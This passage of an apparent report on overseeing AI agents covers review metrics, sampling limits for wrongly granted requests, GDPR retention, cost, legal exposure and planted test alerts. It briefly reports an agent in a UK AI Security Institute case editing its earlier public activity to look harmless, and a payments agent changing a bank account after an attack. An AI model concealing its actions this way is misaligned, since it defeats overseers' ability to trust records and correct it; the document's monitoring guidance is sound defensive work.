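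The share of refusals reviewed can be high even when staff leave requests for sensitive operations unreviewed. If staff review 450 of the day's 500 refusals, the share is 90%, even if the other 50 are all requests for sensitive operations that take longer to understand. Managers should therefore see a separate figure for sensitive operations.

Reports that give the time to a decision should also give the time from the earliest related record to containment. In the OpenAI case, the first would have been 5.5 hours and the second 68 days. Reports should also count alerts that nobody has handled yet, because an average of closed cases leaves them out.

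The number of wrongly granted requests the company finds depends on how thoroughly it checks. Suppose staff check a random sample of 200 grants a month and find nothing wrong. If a random sample of n grants contains no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 200 grants, that limit is 1.5%. At 9,500 grants a day, the clean sample is consistent with as many as about 140 wrongful grants every day.

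Staff would have to check 3,000 grants to bring the limit down to 0.1%, and at ten minutes each that would take 500 hours. Random samples are a poor way to find rare failures, so the company should also check every grant of a sensitive operation. Management should see the number of records checked beside the number of failures. It also shouldn't penalise a team for finding more failures, because that will discourage the team from finding them.

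### Personal data and retention

An agent log contains information about people as well as programs. It shows what clerk A-17 asked for and when, and it may include employees' messages that an agent quoted. After a few months, a manager could use it to compare how fast the clerks work. This is the most serious objection to detailed logs, because the people affected usually have little say over it.

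In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a lawful reason for collecting personal data, to collect only what it needs for its stated purpose, and to delete the data when it no longer needs them. The GDPR sets no fixed deadline for deletion. It still applies when a record uses a code such as A-17 instead of a name, because the company can look up the name. People also have a right to ask for a copy of their data, so the company must be able to find a person's entries.

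A workable policy would limit the log to security, incident review and audit, and forbid its use in performance reviews. Staff would need a case number to open message text, and the system would record each time they did so. The company could let a staff representative inspect that record. It should also tell employees about the log before logging starts. The AI Act will require employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, but only from December 2027 at the earliest, and a company can already do so for any system.

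Retention can differ by material:

| Material | Suggested period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of refused and sensitive requests | 90 days | OpenAI took 69 days to understand what its agents had done |
| Text of other sampled requests | 30 days | Reviewers should have checked the sample by then |
| Structured fields of all requests | 18 months | An auditor may ask about the previous year |
| Records in an open case | Until the case and any claims are over | Investigators and courts may need them |

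These periods are judgements, not legal standards. If the text is part of a high-risk system's logs, the six-month minimum replaces the shorter periods unless data-protection law provides otherwise. The sample record stores the text separately, so the company can delete it without breaking the hash chain.

The answer to the privacy objection is incomplete. A review of an agent's odd request may reveal that a clerk gave it a dishonest instruction, and no company will ignore evidence of fraud just because it collected the evidence for another purpose. Employees also have to trust the company to follow its own rules.

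Data-protection law can also set a deadline for reporting an attack. If supplier 1840 were a person trading under their own name, Monday's unauthorised change to the bank account would be a personal data breach. The company would normally have to report it to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### Cost

Storage costs very little, since the log grows by about 5 megabytes a day, or roughly 2 gigabytes a year, without the message text. Staff time costs far more, because checking 200 grants a month takes about 33 hours, or a fifth of one employee's working time, and investigations and tests add to that.

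The company can cap this cost by fixing the size of the sample and reserving immediate alerts for a short list of sensitive operations, though some wrongful grants will then go unnoticed. A cap also doesn't help a firm of ten people, where the person who runs the agents may be the only one able to read their log. Such a firm could pay an outside service to read it, but then another company would hold its employees' data. A small firm would probably do better to spend the money on removing the payments agent's ability to change bank accounts.

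### Legal exposure

A company's lawyers may worry that a log will be used against it. If the log shows that the company ignored three alerts before a loss, a customer's lawyer will ask why. An opened alert may also establish when the company became aware of an incident, and therefore when a reporting deadline starts.

A commentary for company lawyers on Mondaq takes the opposite view of the risk. It discusses the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and argues that companies will need evidence of what their agents were authorised to do. In the UK case, an agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, which made independent records important. The commentary suggests choosing one important workflow and trying to reconstruct it from records alone, including the agent's instructions, credentials, outside contacts and approvals. It also suggests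 checking which of those records would survive for 90 days.

In a dispute with supplier 1840, the invoice company would have difficulty showing without its log that the false account number came from an invoice and not from its own staff. But if the company used the log, it would also have to disclose that the payments agent held a credential far broader than the agent needed.

The sensible limit on deleting logs is a written retention schedule that software applies automatically, with a named person who can suspend deletion as soon as a claim or investigation seems likely. Routine deletion under such a schedule is much easier to defend than deletion after a complaint arrives. A careless company still has an incentive to keep few records, because having fewer may make it safer in court. Outside the high-risk category, the AI Act sets no minimum, so the company could keep almost none.

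### Logs that nobody reads

A company can comply with every retention rule without ever looking at its logs. IAPP notes that many mid-sized companies have retention policies but can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its records. An auditor who checks only the policy and the storage settings would miss both problems.

The test requests described above can also show whether people respond to alerts. Once a month, the company could plant a request that should trigger an urgent alert, without telling the officer on duty, and time how long someone takes to pause the agent. Each quarter, the auditor could choose three closed cases and ask what changed as a result. If nothing ever changes, either the alerts are poor or the reviews are a formality.

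Staff may learn to recognise the planted requests, and a reviewer can close a real case without thinking about it. Rotating reviewers and having a second person recheck a few closed cases would catch some of these problems, but no measure can prove that a reviewer understood what they read.
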